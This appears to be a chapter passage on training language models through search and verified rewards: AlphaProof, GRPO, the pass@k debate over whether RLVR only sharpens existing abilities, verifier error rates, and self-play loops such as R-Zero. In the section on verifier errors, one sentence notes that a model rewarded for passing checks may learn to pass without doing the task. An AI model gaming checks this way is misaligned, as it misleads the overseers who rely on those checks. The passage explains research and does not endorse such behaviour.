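AlphaProof has no opponent, so it needed another source of problems. People have written few proofs in Lean but many mathematical problems in ordinary language, so Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million of those problems into Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), this produced 80 million formal problems, or about 80 for each original.

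Many of these translations must be inaccurate, and some must turn true statements into false ones. AlphaProof therefore tries both to prove and to disprove each statement. A bad translation is usually still a definite mathematical statement, and Lean can check a proof or disproof of it. Translation errors may make the training less relevant to real mathematics, but they don't train the network on false proofs. Silver and Sutton stress that AlphaProof started with only about 100,000 human-made formal proofs, and that reinforcement learning generated another 100 million.

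This general training took several weeks. For the hardest competition problems, AlphaProof then trained on the problem itself. It generated many variants of the problem and searched for proofs of the variants and the original. Training on each proof it found improved the network for the next search, and this continued until it solved the original problem. A variant might restrict a statement to even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some limit, according to examples from Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind that Rute (2024) relayed in a post on the Lean community's forum.

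The system can learn from easier variants while the full problem is still too hard for it to solve. Training on these variants also blurs the distinction between search at deployment and the loop of repeated search and training, because the weights change while the system works on a single question.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. It solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, at the top of the silver-medal range. The gold threshold was 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

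The conditions differed from the students'. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of 4.5 hours. Both combinatorics problems remained unsolved. Google DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025, more than 15 months after the contest.

AlphaProof showed that the loop can work in a field with no opponent and no fixed list of moves, provided the verifier is exact, though it did not exceed the best people at this kind of mathematics. Its developers also relied on further training to prove at least some of the contest problems, which suggests that more search with fixed weights would have been a poor substitute.

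### How language-model search differs from board search

A Go position offers at most 362 moves, whereas a language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at every step. There are about 10^5,000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 10^640 sequences of 250 moves in Go. These numbers exaggerate the difference, since nearly all token sequences are nonsense and the model gives them almost no probability.

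Overlooked ideas are a more serious problem. AlphaGo Zero occasionally gives extra probability to random moves, which helps because a random legal move is sometimes good, but a random token is almost never the start of a good argument. A new idea in a proof may take a sentence or a page, so the search depends on the model to generate ideas worth trying. AlphaProof has a milder form of the problem. A tactic can contain any formula, so there is no list of legal moves, and the network has to generate the tactics that the search tries.

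The two kinds of search also differ in how well they can judge unfinished work. A Go network trained on millions of finished games evaluates a position in one step. The most direct way to evaluate a half-written solution is to have the language model finish it many times and count the correct answers. If the true success rate is 25%, 16 completions give an estimate with a typical error of 11 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a decent step from a slightly better one. Even so, completing each of three options 16 times at each of 20 steps would take 960 completions for a single problem. A trained value network takes less computation, but the search may then find text that the network rates highly for reasons other than correctness.

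When DeepSeek introduced R1-Zero, it reported that tree search could help a finished model at deployment, but that it had not managed to improve a model through repeated rounds of search and training. It blamed the enormous number of possible continuations and the difficulty of training a good value network. Microsoft's rStar-Math, from the same month, ran four rounds of tree search and training on a small model. But the first round used solutions from a much larger model, so the small model did not start entirely from its own abilities.

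GRPO avoids these problems by scoring only complete answers. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes a useless detour in a successful proof more probable and a good step in a failed one less probable. Over many samples these errors tend to cancel out, but learning is slower than it would be if each step had its own score. In this respect GRPO is closer to REINFORCE, which did worse than expert iteration in Hex.

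Part of the policy improvement theorem's guarantee still holds when a correct verifier is available. If a single attempt succeeds 25% of the time, then picking a verified answer from eight attempts succeeds 90% of the time (1 − 0.75^8), and more attempts can only raise that rate.

The guarantee does not hold for the training step. A small enough GRPO update should raise the average reward on the training problems, but it can make the model worse at some of them or at problems outside the training set.

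Without a verifier, even the search step isn't guaranteed to improve the model's answers. Suppose a developer trains the model on its most common answer to each question. If the right answer to some question comes up in 30% of attempts and one wrong answer in 40%, a vote over many attempts will almost always choose the wrong one. Each round of training on that vote then pushes the 30% closer to zero.

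### Recent attempts to bring back tree search and self-play

By 2026, researchers were trying several ways to give language models what board games provide. One is to let a model make its own tasks. Molfetta and colleagues describe SPIRAL, which trains a language model on games it plays against itself, and Absolute Zero, in which one model both writes and solves tasks that a program can check. SPADE, from August 2026, adjusts its tasks as the model improves. These methods address the lack of a natural curriculum, but Molfetta and colleagues point out that data quality still depends on the current model and its mistakes.

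Another approach is to train a model to act as the verifier. MiniMax's *MaxProof* pairs a verifier that writes assessments of proofs with an evolutionary search that keeps the better candidates and develops them further. The company says that its M3 model passed the human gold-medal threshold on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The result reflects both better training and heavy search at deployment, so it doesn't show how much the training alone contributed.

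Molfetta and colleagues run the tree search in board games, where it works well, and test whether a language model can learn something general from it. They trained AlphaZero-style programs by self-play on four simple games, including Connect Four and a small version of Othello. A separate program then turned the search records into about 15,600 text examples. Each example covers the preferred move, an alternative and, where available, the opponent's likely reply, with every step checked against the rules of the game.

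In the most successful version, the language model wrote its own answer about a position. A frozen teacher then saw both the answer and the search record and gave probabilities for each next token, and training moved the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. As a control, Molfetta and colleagues repeated the procedure with moves from a player that follows fixed rules and does no search. They then gave the language models six mathematics tests, though training had contained only games.

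| Language model | Average before training | After training on the rule-based player | After training on tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

Most of the rise from 24.1 to 36.6 also appeared with the rule-based player (9.8 of the 12.5 points). Tree search added at most 2.7 points for any model. Qwen3-4B-Base had no training beyond pretraining, so much of its improvement may come from learning to work through a problem and give its answer in the required form. The models that had already been trained further gained little or nothing in mathematics.

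The results in games are somewhat better. Across 15 games that were not in the training data, Qwen3-4B-Base won 15% of its games before training, 35% after learning from the rule-based player and 45% after learning from tree search. More varied training games, with altered rules for scoring or movement, also raised its mathematics average to 39.2. But for Llama-3.1-8B, learning from the search records was no better than learning from the rule-based player, even in games. The experiment also tested only half of the loop, because the language model never guided the search and so could not make it stronger.

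## The case that training only makes existing abilities more reliable

Sceptics think that repeated search and training only make a language model's existing abilities more reliable. Their central argument is that a model learning from its own attempts learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because every attempt earns the same reward. Training can therefore only change how often the model gives answers it already gives.

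Suppose training goes through its problems 20 times and the model attempts each problem eight times on each pass, for a total of 160 attempts per problem. A solution that the model writes once in 50 attempts has a 96% chance of appearing at least once, and training can then make it common. For a one-in-a-million solution, the chance is 0.016%.

AlphaGo Zero could start from random play, but a language model has to start from human text because random tokens would almost never earn a reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this starting knowledge as both a help and a limit. It lets the model find some correct answers, but attempts that stray far from it are mostly nonsense, and further training makes such attempts even rarer.

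### Why the number of attempts matters

As with R1-Zero, a higher score after training doesn't show that a model can do anything new, since it may only be using an old method more often. Yue and colleagues therefore compare the trained and starting models by pass@k at large k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. If training had taught the model to solve new problems, it should solve more than the starting model even when both get hundreds of attempts at each problem. A majority vote would be a poor test because it would miss correct answers that a model gives only rarely. Pass@k includes these answers, so it may be much higher than the success rate a user would get in practice.

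To reduce the role of luck, they draw n attempts per problem, count the correct ones (c), and calculate the chance that k attempts picked from the n include at least one correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if two of 1,024 attempts are correct, pass@512 for that problem is 75%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose the starting model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second, so its average pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%. But given 256 attempts, the starting model solves each problem with probability 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%, while the trained model's pass@256 is only 50% because it never solves the second problem. The starting model has the higher pass@k from 69 attempts onward.

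Training on one problem can make a model worse at another because both depend on the same weights. If an approach works on the first problem, training makes the model use it more often on other problems too, and it can replace the approach that the second problem needs.

### Starting models overtake trained ones

Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their starting models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In mathematics, they mainly used base models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Other researchers had trained these with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The six tests ranged from school word problems to the AIME, and k went up to 128 on most tests and 1,024 on the smallest. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples.

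On every test, the trained model did better with few attempts per question, but the starting model overtook it, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and math questions, the largest starting model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. Two models that other teams had trained with different methods began nearly 30 points ahead on the AIME and still lost their lead. Results were similar for math questions about images and for programming, where a solution must pass a suite of tests and guessing almost never works.

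The trained models also solved very few problems that their starting models could not. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight starting model solved 23. The trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. On a set of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not.

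Most mathematics tests check only the final answer, so a lucky guess counts as a solution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. Among the school word problems, each model had 25 such problems. The starting model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23 of its 25.

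For the AIME, the researchers removed questions that the model sometimes answered correctly without reasoning, leaving 18. The starting model had sound reasoning for five of six rarely solved problems (they left out a seventh as unclear), and the trained model for four of six. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of the starting model's rare successes were real.

To follow the change during training, the researchers trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition-level problems and kept another 821 for testing.

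| GRPO training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between training steps 150 and 450, the model improved a lot on its training problems. Its score on new problems rose only three points at pass@1 and fell more than four at pass@256.

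The figures are weaker evidence that training always narrows a model's range. After 150 steps, the trained model scored less than a point below the starting model at k = 256. Yue and colleagues also tried five other training algorithms, and three of them produced models that scored very slightly above the starting model on the test problems. The clear losses came with longer training. But no algorithm produced a clear gain at k = 256, which is the main prediction of the sceptical view.

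The limited variety of a trained model's answers seems to explain only part of why its pass@k is lower than the starting model's. When Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of a trained model's answers until they were as varied as the starting model's, its pass@k rose slightly but stayed lower. Training on 32 attempts per problem instead of eight also helped a little but didn't close the gap.

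Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's solutions were already probable under the starting model. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average of −log p over all tokens in a text, where p is the probability that a model gives each token. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had perplexities at the low end of the range for the starting model's own solutions. They conclude that the starting model was already capable of this reasoning. But an average over a long text can obscure one improbable but decisive idea. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

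In a later conference talk, Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern for Magistral Medium, a model from the company Mistral that they describe as near the frontier in reasoning. They call this experiment preliminary and limit their conclusion to current methods in open research. Later experiments with longer training and other kinds of tasks have challenged that conclusion.

### Learning from a stronger model

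DeepSeek used distillation to train a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on long solutions written by R1, its much larger and stronger reasoning model. Yue and colleagues found that the distilled model scored well above its starting model at every k they tested, whereas a version of the same starting model trained with RLVR did not.

The difference fits the central argument because R1's solutions can contain steps that the small model would almost never write, so training on them can teach it things that its own attempts never would. The result also shows that the small network could learn more than it did through RLVR, just as the Chomp network could learn more than it did through self-play.

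However, the two versions of the Qwen model also learned from different problems and different amounts of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher. It also doesn't show where the teacher's ability came from. DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning on R1 too, and only a comparison of R1 with its own starting model could show how much that training had added.

### Sharpening without outside feedback

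*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise theory of sharpening. It studies a model that improves without outside feedback, using its own confidence as the score. This process can't create information the model lacks, but it can improve the model's answers, because the model may contain good answers that it doesn't produce when it generates text in the usual way.

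Suppose an answer consists of two tokens. The model starts with A 60% of the time and then continues in one of two equally likely ways, so each of those answers has a probability of 30%. It starts with B 40% of the time and always continues the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. A program that always picks the most probable next token starts with A and misses the most probable answer, which starts with B. Huang and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the most probable answer has a probability above 50%.

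In the simplest version of the theory, the score of an answer y to a prompt x is log p(y | x), so the target is the answer the model itself considers most probable. The aim is a model that gives this answer nearly every time, on nearly all prompts. One way to get there is to draw many answers to each prompt, keep the most probable one and train on it. The number of samples needed depends on the *coverage coefficient*, the average over all prompts of

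1 / p(target answer | x)

If every target has a probability of 1%, the coefficient is 100. If the target for one prompt in a hundred instead has a probability of one in a million, the coefficient rises to about 10,100, so a few hard prompts can account for nearly all of it. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. Training on the most probable sample needs close to this minimum. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can need fewer samples, but only if the set of possible models has a helpful structure.

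Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one. This often beat picking the most probable token at each step. Training some of the models on the selected answers also improved those models' results.

Like training on a majority vote, sharpening only helps where the model's most likely answer is right. Repeating the process also adds little, because a fully sharpened model has the same most likely answers as before.

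In RLVR, a proof checker or a test suite supplies information about which answers are right, so training can favour a correct answer to which the model gave a low probability. The limit on information therefore doesn't apply here, but rare answers still take many samples to find.

### Answers outside the starting model's range

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, make a similar argument about RLVR in terms of *support*, the set of answers that a model has a nonzero probability of producing. They prove that a model trained only on its own samples can't learn to produce a correct answer outside the starting model's support, because that answer never appears and so never earns a reward. So even with unlimited attempts, the trained model can't solve a problem that the starting model would never solve.

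The theorem assumes that some answers have a probability of exactly zero, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this rarely holds. Language models give every possible text some probability, so the theorem does not rule out any answer. The argument also leaves out generalisation. Training a neural network on one answer changes the probabilities of others, including answers the model has never sampled.

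To say something about real models, Wu and colleagues replace zero with a small threshold ε, such as one in 10,000. They then derive an upper limit on the probability that a training update can give to a correct answer from below the threshold. Without added exploration, the limit is

e^β · (ε + √(2δ))

Here β is the strength of the reward, and δ is the maximum distance between the starting model and the model before the update. Distance is measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Wu and colleagues conclude that these answers stay negligible in practice, but this holds only if δ is very small, meaning that training has barely changed the model. A δ of 0.01 is about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. With β = 1, that δ already gives a limit of 38%. Raising the success rate on a problem from 1% to 60%, as in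 the crossover example, takes a δ of at least 2.1, which puts the limit above 100%, so it no longer restricts the model.

Another of their results is more informative. Ideal reweighting multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers to a problem by the same factor and reduces those of all wrong answers. If c is the starting success rate, the new one is

e^β c / (1 − c + e^β c)

With c = 1% and β = 5, this is 60%. Under this rule the success rate never falls on any problem, so neither does pass@k. In the crossover example, both problems would have reached 60%. So when a starting model overtakes a trained one, the training has done worse than ideal sharpening, because the trained model has lost answers that the starting model could find. This defect doesn't show whether training can add anything.

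Wu and colleagues counted the problems that several models gained and lost through training. One was ProRL, a small model that Nvidia trained with RLVR for unusually long. The researchers gave ProRL and its starting model 8,192 attempts on each mathematics problem and 2,048 on most of the others. Of 3,404 problems, both models solved 2,400 and neither solved 805. ProRL failed on 163 that the starting model had solved, and solved 36 that the starting model had not. Larger models changed less. One with 14 billion weights lost 23 problems and gained 16.

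They also tested ProRL on puzzles that a program can generate in any number. On puzzles about family relationships, the starting model solved 14% with one attempt each and all of them with 1,024. The trained model solved 84% with one attempt and only 88% with 1,024, which closely matches the crossover example. On one type of graph-colouring puzzle, training raised the success rate for a single attempt from almost zero to 88%. This was probably not a new ability, because the starting model solved 90% of the same puzzles when it had 4,096 attempts.

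The trained model stayed ahead of the base model on two other kinds of puzzle at every number of attempts tested, up to 16,384 in one case. This doesn't fit the idea that the base model's abilities set a simple ceiling on the trained model's, though the base model might have caught up with more attempts. Even 8,192 failures in a row show only that a model's success rate on a puzzle is probably below about one in 2,700.

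### What sharpening can still achieve

Even if training only makes existing abilities more reliable, it could still improve models a lot. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the trained 7-billion-weight model solved at most 29% of the test problems in a single attempt, while the starting model solved 69% of them within 256 attempts. Training that made the model solve all of that 69% on the first attempt would more than double its single-attempt score.

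Sharpening can also make long tasks feasible. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raised the reliability of each step to 95%, the model would succeed 36% of the time without having learned any new kind of step. Wu and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain the additional problems that models could solve after ProRL training, but they did not test it. If they are right, making each step more reliable could let a model solve problems that its starting model could not, and the first two views would partly agree.

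Sharpening can also take a model beyond its demonstrators. The chess networks trained by Zhang and colleagues outplayed the people they had learned from, but only when they chose moves at a low *temperature*. A temperature T raises each move's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. In the earlier example, the right move had a probability of 60% and the four mistakes had 10% each. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the right move has a probability of 90%, and at T = 0.25 it has 99.7%. The networks did best at T = 0.001, where they almost always play their most probable move.

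Zhang and colleagues rated each network on 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, which they set to three of its lower levels. Most of the benefit of a low temperature came from a small share of positions, probably those where an ordinary player's blunder would decide the game.

A network trained on several experts can learn the best move even when most of them don't reliably play it. For example, three specialists might each play perfectly in a different third of all positions and choose at random among 30 legal moves in the rest. A network trained on all three gives the best move a probability of about 36% and every other move about 2%, so at a low temperature it plays perfectly in every position. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also prove that a network can outplay a single teacher whose mistakes are random by leaving out the mistakes.

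Real players' mistakes are less random, and a vote doesn't remove a mistake that most players share. A low temperature can also remove good moves. If one player in 20 finds a winning sacrifice and the other 19 choose the same weaker move, the network learns to prefer the weaker move and never plays the sacrifice at a low temperature. A vote among the players also discards the sacrifice, but a verifier could identify it and training could then make it common.

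## The case that the loop reaches only as far as its answers can be checked

The rare winning sacrifice also illustrates the third view, that repeated search and training can go beyond human data because a verifier adds information the data lacks. On this view, the loop stops making progress when the verifier can no longer tell good answers from bad ones.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. Checking a finished Sudoku takes seconds, while solving one takes much longer. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. Some tasks are harder to check than to attempt. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but it takes years to find out whether it works.

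Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training: people agree on what counts as a good solution, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely matches the solution's real quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Developers can sometimes create these properties in advance, for instance by writing enough tests for a programming problem. As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This may partly be a selection effect, since, as Wei notes, benchmarks that are hard to score rarely become popular.

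In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy asks whether an AI system can practise a task. Practice requires a fresh start for each attempt, many attempts made efficiently, and an automatic reward. He expects rapid progress on such tasks, possibly beyond the ability of top experts. Progress on other tasks has to come from imitation, or from skills that happen to carry over from tasks the system can practise.

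But an easy check doesn't guarantee that the loop will find a correct answer. A computer can confirm the prime factors of a 600-digit number almost instantly, yet nobody knows a way for ordinary computers to find two 300-digit factors in a feasible time. Near misses get no credit, so a learner sees the same result after every failed attempt. Wei's prediction covers only tasks that are possible to solve, and often nobody can know beforehand which ones are. In the programming experiments by Yue and colleagues, training narrowed the range of problems a model could solve even though test suites checked the solutions. Even if a good verifier is necessary, it isn't enough, because how close a system gets to the limit also depends on the search and the training.

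### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can also check its own answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) studies when this helps. A model generates many answers, scores them itself, and trains on the ones it scores highly. The *generation-verification gap* is the average quality of the selected answers minus the average quality of all the answers. If 40% of all answers are right and 55% of the selected ones are, the gap is 15 percentage points. Training the model to copy the selected answers could raise its accuracy by at most that much in one round. The gap can be negative if the model tends to score its wrong answers higher than its right ones.

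Song and colleagues found a large gap on Sudoku only in the biggest models. Small models had none, presumably because checking a puzzle still takes some skill. The gap was close to zero on trivia questions. A model that doesn't know who won a prize usually can't pick out the right name among its guesses. One version of the gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pre-training, which suggests that larger models can improve themselves more. But when Song and colleagues repeated the procedure, the gains stopped after two or three rounds.

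*Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats this gap as the driver of self-improvement. An example shows why the gains might run out so quickly. Suppose a model gets 40% of answers right, and 60% of the answers it selects are right. If each round closes half the remaining gap, the model reaches 50%, 55% and 57.5% over three rounds, which is most of what it can gain. It can pass 60% only if training also improves its ability to pick right answers.

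Later work suggests that the result on trivia depends on which facts are tested. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with more training. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap because it harmed recall more than recognition. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The gap appeared for facts that the training data had probably mentioned often enough for the models to recognise but not to recall.

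A test of very familiar or very obscure facts would therefore show almost no gap. Even a large gap would only help a model recover facts already in its data. Recognition can also fail. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and retrained the models, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

They distinguish this factual gap from two others. In a *computational* gap, as in Sudoku, the model can check whether an answer is right even if nobody has seen it before. In an *aesthetic* gap, it can recognise good writing that it couldn't have produced, but its judgement can't be checked objectively. The computational gap offers the clearest route beyond the training data.

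### From exact checks to weak ones

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) ranks evidence by strength, from a model's assessment of its own work to a computer-checked proof. The table below similarly ranks the verifiers that developers commonly use for training, starting with the most exact.

| Verifier | What a pass shows | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game | The player won this game | The opponent may have played badly |
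| Proof checker | The formal statement is true | The formal statement may not be the intended one |
| Answer key | The final answer matches | The reasoning may be wrong, or the key may be |
| Test suite | The program works on the tested cases | It may fail on others |
| Model judge | The judge finds the answer convincing | The judge may share the model's mistakes |
| Majority vote | The model gives this answer most often | Its most common answer may be wrong |

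Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, points out another difference that matters for going beyond human knowledge. Some checks work without a known answer. A proof checker can confirm a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, and a test suite can confirm a program that no programmer has managed to write. An answer key, though, exists only if someone already knows the answer. Training with an answer key can still make a model better than its demonstrators or its starting model. But to solve an open problem, the model would have to apply what it learned from problems with known answers, and people would need another way to check the result.

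Even an exact verifier can't judge every possible answer. For example, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary computer program eventually stops. A verifier can avoid this problem by requiring a proof with each program, but it then rejects correct programs whose writers can't prove them correct. Lean likewise accepts a theorem only with a proof it can check, which is why every proof AlphaProof trained on was reliable.

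Without such a proof, a verifier may still find mistakes. Hasan and colleagues built AutoFyn to improve an answer over many rounds of search with fixed weights. In olympiad mathematics, it tries to refute the steps of a written proof by searching small cases for counterexamples and checking calculations with algebra software. A counterexample disproves a step, but failing to find one does not prove the step correct. Hasan and colleagues think these checks are enough for olympiad problems, but that research mathematics would need a proof assistant such as Lean. They also note that tree search in games provably improves on the network that guides it, while AutoFyn has no such guarantee because its verifier can accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

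### What a small error rate does

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers to a hard problem are right. A verifier accepts all of these, but it also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so about five of every six accepted answers are wrong. In general, if a share c of the answers is right and a share f of the wrong answers passes, the share of accepted answers that are right is

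c / (c + f(1 − c))

On an easier problem that the model gets right half the time, 95% of the answers the same verifier accepts are right. So a verifier can look reliable on problems the model often solves and still fail on the hard ones, where the loop might take the model beyond its starting abilities. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the right answer, f must be no higher than about one in a million for even half of the accepted answers to be right. Only the most exact verifiers in the table can come close to that.

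In the example with 1%, the first round of training still helps. A model that copied the accepted answers exactly would be right 17% of the time. If the verifier's errors are random, so that a wrong answer that passed once will probably fail the next time, the model reaches 80% after the second round and 99% after the third. If the verifier always accepts the same wrong answers, everything the model now writes will pass, and its accuracy stays at 17%.

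A test suite with a missing case makes the same mistake every time, so running it again doesn't help, though a second suite by a different programmer might. The example also assumes that the verifier's error rate stays at 5%, but training can raise it, because a model rewarded for passing may learn to pass without doing the task.

### Loops without outside answers

Some developers have tried to run the loop without any human-written problems or answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did this with programming tasks, whose answers a computer checked exactly by running code. The model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples.

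The model also earns a reward for writing useful tasks. The reward for each task is the share of the model's attempts that fail, so a task it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. Tasks it always or never solves earn nothing. The tasks have to get harder as the model improves, so they play a similar role to the equally strong opponent in self-play.

Although the training tasks contained only code, the average score on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 points for a general Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and by 15.2 points for a version specialised in code. Larger models gained more, with specialised models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on average. Zhao and colleagues' term "zero data" refers only to the training problems, as the starting models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code. As with R1-Zero, the higher scores may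 reflect only greater reliability.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also gave up the exact check. The method starts with two copies of the same model. One, the questioner, writes mathematics problems, and the other, the solver, answers each one several times. The solver's most common answer serves as the answer key. The questioner earns the highest reward when about half the solver's answers match that key, because such problems are neither too easy nor too hard. After three rounds, the average mathematics score had risen by 6.49 points.

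But the answer key became less accurate as the problems got harder. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated accuracy of R-Zero's answers fell from 79% to 63%. In VisPlay, a similar method for questions about images, it fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests peaked in the third round at 2.9 points above its starting score, then fell to 11.6 points below it by the tenth.

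One reason was that many questions made no sense. The questioner earns a reward for making the solver unsure, and a question with a missing condition can do this just as a hard one can. Li and colleagues had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assess 200 questions from each of the first five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. R-Zero also discards questions on which the solver's answers agree too much or too little, and this filter made the problem worse. Of the questions it kept in the fifth round, only 28% were valid.

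To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained the same starting model separately on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets included the same 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in the original set, and GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired them in the second. The model averaged 46.2 before training, 46.5 after training on the original set, and 49.9 after training on the repaired set.

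The questions also became repetitive. Three types of question made up almost 60% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it compares only the wording, so it missed problems repeated with new numbers or notation.

Li and colleagues repaired both faults. They first taught the solver to reject invalid questions, using a pool of about five rounds' worth of R-Zero questions and labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. During the loop, a frozen copy of the starting model compared each new question with eight others, and the questioner earned no reward if the question matched any of them. A new question has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of passing if 10% of the other questions are of the same type, and a 6% chance if 30% are.

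With these changes, the model kept its gains for ten rounds and finished 5.75 points above the starting model, its best result so far. The preliminary training accounted for only 0.9 points of that gain. However, the loop now relied on outside information, because a stronger model had taught the solver what a valid question looks like.

Other loops without outside answers have had mixed results. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained models to answer questions with the help of a search engine. The models peaked within about 50 training steps, and training after the early rounds brought little or no improvement. *MM-Zero* (2026) raised a model's average accuracy in visual mathematics from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds and to 56.6% in the fifth, when it was still rising. Five rounds may be too few to detect a decline, though, since R-Zero also looked successful for its first three.

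### A few outside answers

If a lack of reliable answers causes these declines, even a few should help. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* uses a program to get more reliable answers. A model describes an image as a list of claims, such as the colour and position of each object, and a checker tests the claims one at a time. The program then writes questions about the description and computes the answers. A mistake shared by most of the solver's attempts can no longer make an answer wrong, though an error in the description still can.

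*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts with known answers to a small set of easy problems and lets the model label harder ones itself over three rounds. The accuracy of these labels rose, whereas R-Zero's fell. With answers to only 10% of the problems, the method did better on five mathematics tests than ordinary GRPO with answers to all of them. This supports the idea that a little outside information can stabilise the loop, and it shows that results depend on more than the number of verified answers.

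An outside answer can help produce an attempt as well as check one. In *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the known answer to a copy of the model, which writes reasoning that leads to it. The model then learns to reason in that way without seeing the answer, much as in STaR, so it can learn even when all its own attempts fail. After ten hours of training, Qwen3-8B scored 82.9% on chemistry questions with this method and 73.9% with GRPO, up from 41.5% before training. In biology the two methods were almost equal, at 69.0% and 68.1%.

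These results weaken the sceptics' argument that a model can't learn from a problem it never solves. It sometimes can if it is given the answer, because it may then be quite likely to produce a solution that it would almost never find by itself. But the method needs the answer in advance, so it can't be used directly on an open problem.

### Model collapse

R-Zero's decline resembles an older problem with AI systems that learn from their own output. In 2023 and 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text written by the previous one. The models underwent what the researchers called *model collapse*, in which rare content disappeared first and the text eventually became repetitive or meaningless.

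Random sampling alone is enough to make models trained on other models' output start losing rare topics. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare bird, and each new model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that none of those sentences mentions the bird is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A model that learns only from sentences without the bird will hardly ever mention it, so the next model probably won't learn about it either. Over many generations, most rare topics disappear this way.

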